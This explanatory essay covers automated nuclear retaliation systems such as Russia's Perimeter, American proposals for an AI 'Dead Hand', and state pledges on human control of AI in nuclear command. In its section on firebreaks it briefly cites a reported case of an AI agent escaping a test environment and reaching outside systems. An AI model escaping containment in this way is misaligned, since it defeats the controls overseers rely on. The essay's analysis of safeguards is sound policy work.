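As far as outsiders can tell, no government lets a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. But Soviet officials considered it, and Russia still maintains a system that came out of that work. Two American writers want the United States to build its own system. Automatic retaliation might deter an enemy who hopes to escape punishment by killing the other side's leaders, but it might also start a nuclear war over a mistake that a person would have caught.

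### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders and cut its communications before anyone could order retaliation. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, gave them a backup way to send the order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a book by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's arsenal, describes how Perimeter's command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in surviving silos can then launch without their crews doing anything.

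Perimeter only transmits the order. Normally the supreme commander, now Russia's president, has to give it. According to the chapter, officers at a central or reserve command post can give it instead, using their own codes, if all of these conditions hold:

- The supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably after a warning of attack or during a severe crisis.
- Equipment confirms that the command post has lost contact with the supreme commander.
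- Sensors, including seismic ones, have recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

Requiring evidence of explosions before retaliating is a strong safeguard, because if a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles, there would be no seismic signal to confirm the false alarm. According to a 2019 post on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, any Russian retaliatory launch appears to require confirmed explosions.

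Perimeter may have made the Cold War somewhat safer, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. But the system cannot protect the missiles. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, pointed out that by the time Perimeter was activated, Russia would be able to launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

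### Could it launch without anyone?

Under the original plan, once the supreme commander activated the system, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless someone sent an order to stop within a set time. According to Podvig's chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this version because the countdown might be impossible to stop.

Some officials still wanted full automation. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for the arms industry. He complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the adversary that it was on.

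Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter had never had an automatic response. Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) says that automatic operation is possible in principle and that the capability already existed in the 1980s. The two accounts differ on what the equipment could do, but both say Soviet commanders did not run it automatically.

Accounts also differ on what happened to Perimeter after the Cold War. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* includes both a claim by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, that Russia took it off duty in 1995 and Yesin's statement that it works and has been improved. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. Karakayev was in a much better position to know than Timoshenko, though he had an interest in making Russia's deterrent look strong.

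In September 2026 the Sunday Times and two other news organisations reported a big expansion of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, and called it a revival of Perimeter. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes purchases of about 20,000 tonnes of steel and a Russian colonel's statement that the site went on combat duty in 2023. Podvig replied that Perimeter could not have been reactivated because it was never switched off, and that the bunker is only one of many reserve command posts.

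Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now run in a fully automatic mode. Podvig thinks this matters less than it seems, because if an officer deep in a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, replacing the officer with an automatic switch would change little. He worries more about the earlier stage, when people and computers judge a warning and the leader decides whether to authorise retaliation.

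Officers do not always obey the light, though he is right that one who always did would add no protection. Podvig cites a case, described by the former Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich, in which a command centre sent the preliminary command by mistake. One missile division carried out the procedures and raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

### Why tie your own hands?

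Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliation cannot save anyone there and would kill millions of people elsewhere, so an attacker might hope that the surviving officers would refuse to launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation may make the threat of retaliation easier to believe, because a computer would launch even when launching is irrational, unless someone programmed it not to.

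Strategists compare automatic retaliation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

A simple calculation shows when this would help. Suppose an attacker values a successful strike at 10 and would lose 100 if the victim retaliated. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below:

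10 ÷ 100 = 10%

If an attacker thinks that killing a country's leaders would cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, an automatic system that raised the chance to 95% would prevent the attack. If the chance would be 60% without the system, the system would add nothing, because the attacker would already be deterred. Automation is therefore most useful to a country whose retaliation is in serious doubt.

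The attacker also has to know about the system to be deterred by it. Timoshenko says the United States learned of Perimeter only in 1993, from one of its developers. If so, Perimeter reassured Soviet leaders during the Cold War without deterring anyone.

Even when a country announces that its retaliation is automatic, the claim is hard to believe because the other side cannot inspect the software or see whether it has an off switch. An off switch could weaken deterrence, since an enemy may expect leaders to use it, but without one they cannot stop a launch that begins by mistake. If both sides give up the ability to cancel a launch, neither can back down to avoid a nuclear war.

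### Does the United States need one?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy command centres before being detected. Lowther and McGiffin proposed, as one possible answer, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

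About five years later, they gave more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and warn the adversary, much as Belyakov had suggested in 1985.

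The American proposal is riskier than Perimeter in one important way, because in automatic mode it would respond to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. A false warning like those of 1979 and 1980 could therefore set it off. Lowther and McGiffin would require several differently designed algorithms to agree, and would call in a person if they didn't. That would catch many errors, but algorithms that receive the same corrupted data may all wrongly agree that an attack is under way, and then no person would be called in to check.

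The critics Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, called for a more precise debate. They objected both to dismissing automatic retaliation as crazy and to the vagueness of the original proposal. The later version of the proposal is more specific, but it gives no estimate of how often the system would be wrong.

The United States also has less need for such a system than Russia does. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. The main reason is probably that submarines carry more than half of deployed US strategic warheads, and submarines at sea do not have to fire before an attack lands. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, and Podvig's chapter describes Soviet command as so centralised that killing the top leaders could have prevented retaliation. In the United States,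 launch authority passes to a successor if the president dies, and airborne command posts can send the order.

Submarines still need to receive the order to launch, so Lowther and McGiffin are right to worry about communications. More transmitters and aircraft would address this without letting software decide whether to launch. Lowther and McGiffin themselves list a stronger second strike, including missiles moved by road and rail, as an alternative. They object that it would mean accepting many American deaths in the first attack, but a faster launch would not stop warheads already on their way either.

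Their proposal to involve presidents in planning is easier to support. They note that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises and would face the decision without practice. Even without an automatic mode, a president could rehearse these choices and have them ready in an emergency.

### Threatening NATO by computer

Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a state could instead use automation to coerce others, for example by invading a neighbour and programming a nuclear response to anyone who intervened. The trigger would then be a conventional military action, which is far more likely than the destruction of a government and easier for a machine to misclassify.

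Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment to test whether such a threat might work. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia because of its large arsenal, its history of nuclear threats and its past use of a semi-automated system. They also note that Russia has not made a public commitment to human control like those of the United States, China, Britain and France.

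They ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and then on members of parliament (MPs). The second and third versions left out the sentences stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Each MP read both kinds of threat, in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed answers.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
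|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both threats) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | Higher: support for defying Russia fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

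In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Automation made people more cautious, but overall support for defying Russia remained between 42% and 47%.

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify retreating from a machine. The result could also be fragile, since a difference of nine percentage points among 117 people is only about ten MPs.

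A survey also cannot reproduce the most difficult part of making such a threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the first version, that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to decide whether Putin was bluffing, and its ministers would have military advice, allies to consult and time to look for ways around the threat. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could make a threat more frightening, but weak evidence that it would win a crisis.

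The survey also measured only the first reaction. NATO might later respond to a real automated threat by attacking the system's sensors or automating its own forces. In the survey's first sample, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending, but people were already so alarmed by the nuclear threat that there was little room for a further rise.

### How a small risk adds up

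A country might keep an automatic system for decades, so even a small yearly risk matters. Suppose the chance of a false activation is 0.1% a year, and the same every year. The chance of at least one in 30 years is:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

If two rival countries each had such a system, the chance of a false activation would be about 6%. If the chance were 1% a year, a single system would have a 26% chance of a false activation over 30 years.

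No one knows how likely Dead Hand is to cause an accidental launch. Analysts at RAND treat a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an unintended nuclear conflict. Under the conditions in Podvig's chapter, an accidental launch would require a false report of explosions, a loss of contact and prior authorisation all at once. In peacetime, that seems much less likely than a false missile warning. It would be more plausible in a conventional war, because strikes on command posts could cut communications while leaders were already considering whether to authorise retaliation.

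The risk of a false launch has to be compared with the risk of attack that the system removes. If a false launch and a deliberate attack would be equally disastrous, a system with a 0.1% yearly risk of false launch must lower the yearly chance of attack by more than 0.1 percentage points to reduce the overall danger. If the chance of attack was only 0.05% without the system, even perfect deterrence would not make up for the risk of accidents.

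Lowther and McGiffin could reply that their system would be automatic only in a crisis. If a president switched it on for two weeks in 30 years, the risk would be about 0.4% instead of 3%, even if each of those days was 100 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. That reduction depends on the president switching the system off again, which might be difficult while the adversary still seemed about to attack.

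### Leaving the decision to people

Britain uses sealed letters, rather than automation, to preserve its ability to retaliate. Each new prime minister writes these "letters of last resort", which the country's missile submarines carry. The reported choices are to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally's forces or leave the decision to the commander.

The letters do not promise retaliation, and prime ministers keep their contents secret, but deterrence doesn't require certainty. In the earlier example, if an attacker thought there was a 50% chance that the letter ordered retaliation, that would still be well above the 10% threshold. The submarine is also hidden, so its commander can spend hours or days checking whether Britain has been destroyed. The main drawback is that the prime minister writes the letter without knowing who will attack or why. The pre-selected responses in the American proposal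 have the same problem.

Delegating launch authority to commanders who lose contact with their leaders also keeps the decision with people, and it suits land-based missiles, whose commanders may not have days to wait. Schwartz and Horowitz note that an officer may be less restrained than a national leader, which can make a threat more credible but also makes delegation dangerous.

Podvig's chapter describes Perimeter as a form of delegation with automatic checks. The officers in the bunker can launch only after the equipment has confirmed that contact is lost and that nuclear weapons have exploded. A government that wanted to guarantee retaliation could likewise use automation to stop officers from launching too early, while still requiring a person to give the order.

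## What have governments agreed about AI and nuclear weapons, and can it be checked?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people must control nuclear weapons. They have no treaty on AI in nuclear command, and they have not agreed what control means or how to check it. Their pledges do not limit the use of AI to find launchers and submarines.

### Who has promised what

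The table gives each state's most relevant wording. The pledges come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | National report, May 2026 |
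| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 |
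| Russia | Human "involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | National report, 2026 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Comment on a 2024 UN resolution |
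| Israel, North Korea | No public pledge | |

The United States, Britain and France submitted their 2022 paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their promise covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, so it includes the work of the analysts and warning officers whose reports reach a president. But Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

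The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and that human control was a good place to start.

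Congress put a version of the principle into the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Under the act, US policy is that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The requirement does not cover the information behind that decision.

American support for international statements has been less steady. A 2023 State Department draft declaration on military AI included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. The promise reappeared in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed. China did not sign it, and the organisers had not invited Russia, according to Fortune (2024). At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, both the United States and China declined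 to join the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The Trump administration's report of May 2026 also differs slightly from earlier US policy. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a president's decisions. The Trump administration promises one "in all cases" but leaves out the phrase about critical actions, so having a single person somewhere in the process might be enough to keep the promise. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, and the change may be only stylistic.

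### The UN vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. It demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they carry out those policies, as far as their security allows.

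No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated the three countries' 2022 promise. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), Russia thought the General Assembly should not take up the matter until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states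 run their command systems and in what they disclose.

The Western objection is a weak reason to vote no, since the resolution does not forbid AI in NC3 and its main demand resembles what the three governments had already promised. Mennesson and Harjani's explanation, that the opponents wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, is more convincing. The US delegation said something similar about a companion resolution on military AI, warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

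Russia's objection would be stronger if the nuclear-armed states were discussing the matter. The five that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have an official dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but in early 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

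The 2026 NPT review conference could have started such talks. Beforehand, a statement published by the European Leadership Network (2026) urged the five to jointly support "fail-safe" measures, which are safeguards against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. But Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the conference ended in May without consensus. The conference's main contribution on AI was the national reports submitted for it, which include the American and Russian pledges in the table. ETV Bharat reports that in early December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

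### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most active talks on AI are between the United States and China. Their first official meeting on it, in Geneva in May 2024, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi set up a new dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* adds that the two militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communications. The White House's description of the incident channel does not mention nuclear weapons, but officials who got used to explaining AI failures to each other might find it easier to explain one during a nuclear crisis.

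Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But no written statement after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control.

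Bessent's wording is also loose. An officer who approved the first strike of a campaign would count as "involved" even if software chose every later target. The 2024 statement is still the better commitment on nuclear weapons, because both governments published it.

Trump, Xi and Putin's joint declaration in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

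### What "human control" leaves open

In 2012 the US Defense Department defined a person as "in the loop" if a weapon can attack only targets that the person has selected and authorised. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but the person can stop it, as with Patriot in automatic mode. These terms suit a single weapon much better than a government's decision to go to war.

Suppose 400 intelligence reports arrive in the hours before a missile warning. An AI system picks ten, summarizes them in a paragraph and drafts three possible responses, all military. An officer approves the paragraph without looking at the other 390 reports. The president reads the paragraph, talks to advisers for six minutes and chooses the second response. This satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision. It satisfies the 2022 promise only if the officer's approval counts as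 "control and involvement".

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a more useful minimum. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A military could test all of this in exercises, for instance by planting an error in an AI summary and seeing whether officers found it. The time condition would often be the hardest to meet. An officer who needs 30 seconds to trace each claim to its source could check only ten of a briefing's 40 claims in five minutes.

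Governments may not want to be so precise. Russia told the UN that it considers human control an important constraint, but it opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan's pledge uses that phrase. Saltini found in 2023 that all five NPT nuclear powers accepted the idea of humans in the loop, though it was unclear how far they agreed on what it meant. SIPRI (2025) found that views still differed.

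The vagueness probably made the pledges possible, because a precise definition would require states to reveal how their command systems work. Russia's wording is compatible with Perimeter, for example, since officers in a bunker give the order after the equipment confirms that the conditions hold. A stricter text might require Russia to explain how much those officers can question the equipment's readings.

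### Can anyone verify the software?

Arms-control inspectors have traditionally measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

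Fujimoto and Benz say that nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they could, a state would have to show a rival some of its most secret software, and the rival might learn how to attack it.

Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that a state was using the software it had shown them. They could record a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the whole program and changes if anyone alters the program. But they would have to trust the computer that reported the fingerprint. The rule requiring a person to approve a launch might be a single setting, which an engineer could change minutes after the inspectors left. It would have been far harder to hide 100 extra missiles from inspectors under New START, which expired in February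 2026.

Physical barriers are easier to show. A state could let visitors see that two people must turn keys to launch a missile, and that no cable connects the warning computers to the launch equipment. This would be better evidence than a statement in a national report, though it would not prove that there was no second route or that the people with the keys would ever refuse to turn them.

States may keep an agreement that no one can verify if they have little reason to break it. A state that secretly automated its launch decision would risk starting a nuclear war by accident, and the system would not deter anyone because no one would know about it. The pledges are least reliable in the states that most fear a disarming strike, because those states have the most reason to automate.

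### Safeguards that need no inspectors

A state can make its own systems safer whatever its rivals do. The Federation of American Scientists proposes tests designed for each use of AI in nuclear systems, because a program that passes ordinary software checks may still be far too unreliable for missile warning. Many of these systems will be secret or cut off from outside networks, so developers, officers and testers would also need secure ways to work together.

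Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and how they limit its risks, with independent audits to check the reports. U.S. Senate investigators and the GAO set a precedent in 1980 and 1981 by publishing detailed accounts of NORAD's false alarms while the system that produced them was still in service. Militaries will object that reporting weaknesses helps an enemy exploit them. Giving legislators a secret report and publishing a shorter one would address much of that objection, but rival governments would learn less.

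Governments could also exchange information about their practices. The European Leadership Network's commentary takes the Vienna Document as a model. Under that agreement, which dates from the end of the Cold War, members of Europe's main security organisation exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. States could start by explaining how they apply human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, neither of which would require them to reveal code.

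Saltini proposed going further, with a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as language models, into NC3, but this would face the same verification problem. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February meeting doubted that states could create an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI, partly because private companies lead its development. They wanted those companies to set their own "redlines" against giving AI launch authority.

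The most practical proposal is the firebreak, a barrier that prevents an AI output from triggering a nuclear step. For example, a classifier that detects launchers leaving a base could send an alert to an analyst, but it could not electronically raise alert levels, assign new targets or open an emergency conference. Engineers can enforce this with a one-way data link that lets the AI receive sensor data but not send commands back. An officer who wanted to raise the alert level would have to use a separate system.

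Kimball would like nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on such barriers. The Federation of American Scientists also uses the word for an administrative rule that would bar moving an AI tool from a support job to a more sensitive one without new tests and new approval.

The European Leadership Network's commentary supports the case for several layers of firebreaks by citing a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The breach shows that instructions are not enough to contain an AI agent, though not that one could get into a nuclear network. Shanahan likewise expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task.

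But firebreaks cannot stop people from acting on an AI's mistakes. A one-way link would not have stopped the analysts in the earlier example from including a classifier's mistake about eight trucks in their briefings. Firebreaks therefore work best alongside labels that show which claims came from AI. A military that values speed may resist both because each adds a step.

### Limits on tracking

Even a perfect guarantee of human control would not reassure a state that thought a rival could find its weapons. Gottemoeller's idea of sanctuaries addresses that fear more directly. States could agree to keep their attack submarines out of the waters where the other side's missile submarines patrol.

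The United States has strong reasons to refuse a closed zone. It would give up the chance to destroy Russian or Chinese missile submarines in a war, and would get little in return, because its own submarines already hide successfully in the open ocean. Attack submarines also gather intelligence and threaten surface ships, so a closed zone would restrict much more than the hunt for missile submarines. In the South China Sea, agreeing to one might look like accepting China's claims to disputed waters. Russia or China might be unable to publicly prove a violation without revealing what their seabed sensors can do.

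A ban on attacking satellites would protect the early-warning satellites that help leaders recognise a false alarm, but also the radar satellites that search for mobile launchers. China and Russia therefore have reason to keep weapons that could disable US satellites, even though they say they oppose weapons in space. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* summarises a joint statement in which they condemned US plans for interceptors in orbit. A ban on space weapons would require the United States to abandon those interceptors. In 2025 the United States requested a vote on a UN resolution against an arms race in space, which passed by 177 to 2 with one abstention, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows UN disarmament debates.

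A narrower rule might have a better chance. Many early-warning satellites orbit tens of thousands of kilometres up, while imaging satellites usually fly at a few hundred. States could agree not to interfere with the high satellites but remain free to jam radar satellites passing over their own launchers. But the distinction is becoming less clear as the United States puts new missile-tracking satellites into lower orbits.

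### Ending launch on warning

Giving up launch on warning would reduce the danger from false alarms, whatever their cause. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

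A government could promise not to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded, but its rivals could not verify this. It could instead remove warheads from its missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. Inspectors could check that, but in a crisis rivals might race to refit their warheads. Suppose two rivals each store 400 warheads and can refit 20 an hour. If one starts six hours before the other, it will have 120 warheads ready when the other has none. This head start would matter much less if both had submarines at sea.

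The United States could therefore give up launch on warning by itself more safely than Russia or China could. It has refused partly because the possibility of an early launch helps deter an attack on its silos. Russia depends more on land-based missiles and fears losing its leaders before they can give an order. China seems to have built its new silos largely to launch on warning, so it would be giving up a protection it has only just acquired. Russia and China could more easily agree to give up launch on warning if their forces were better hidden, which is another reason limits on tracking matter.

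### The Rome appeal

On 16 July 2026, more than 200 people meeting in Rome, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. They called for meaningful human control, more time for decisions, better crisis communications, and reviews of how AI might take over or manipulate nuclear forces. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The European Leadership Network's commentary supports these aims but predicts that a treaty will take time, and recommends starting with measures such as hotlines and regular reviews.

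The main difficulty for such a treaty is the word "reckless". Every nuclear-armed state would call its own use of AI careful, and three of them voted against a non-binding resolution because they thought it said too little about AI's benefits. Nuclear-armed states might more easily accept a ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, since seven of the nine already endorse human control in some form. The ban would not address AI that selects the evidence, and no one could fully verify compliance. But it would replace seven differently worded promises with one binding commitment that Israel and North Korea could also join.
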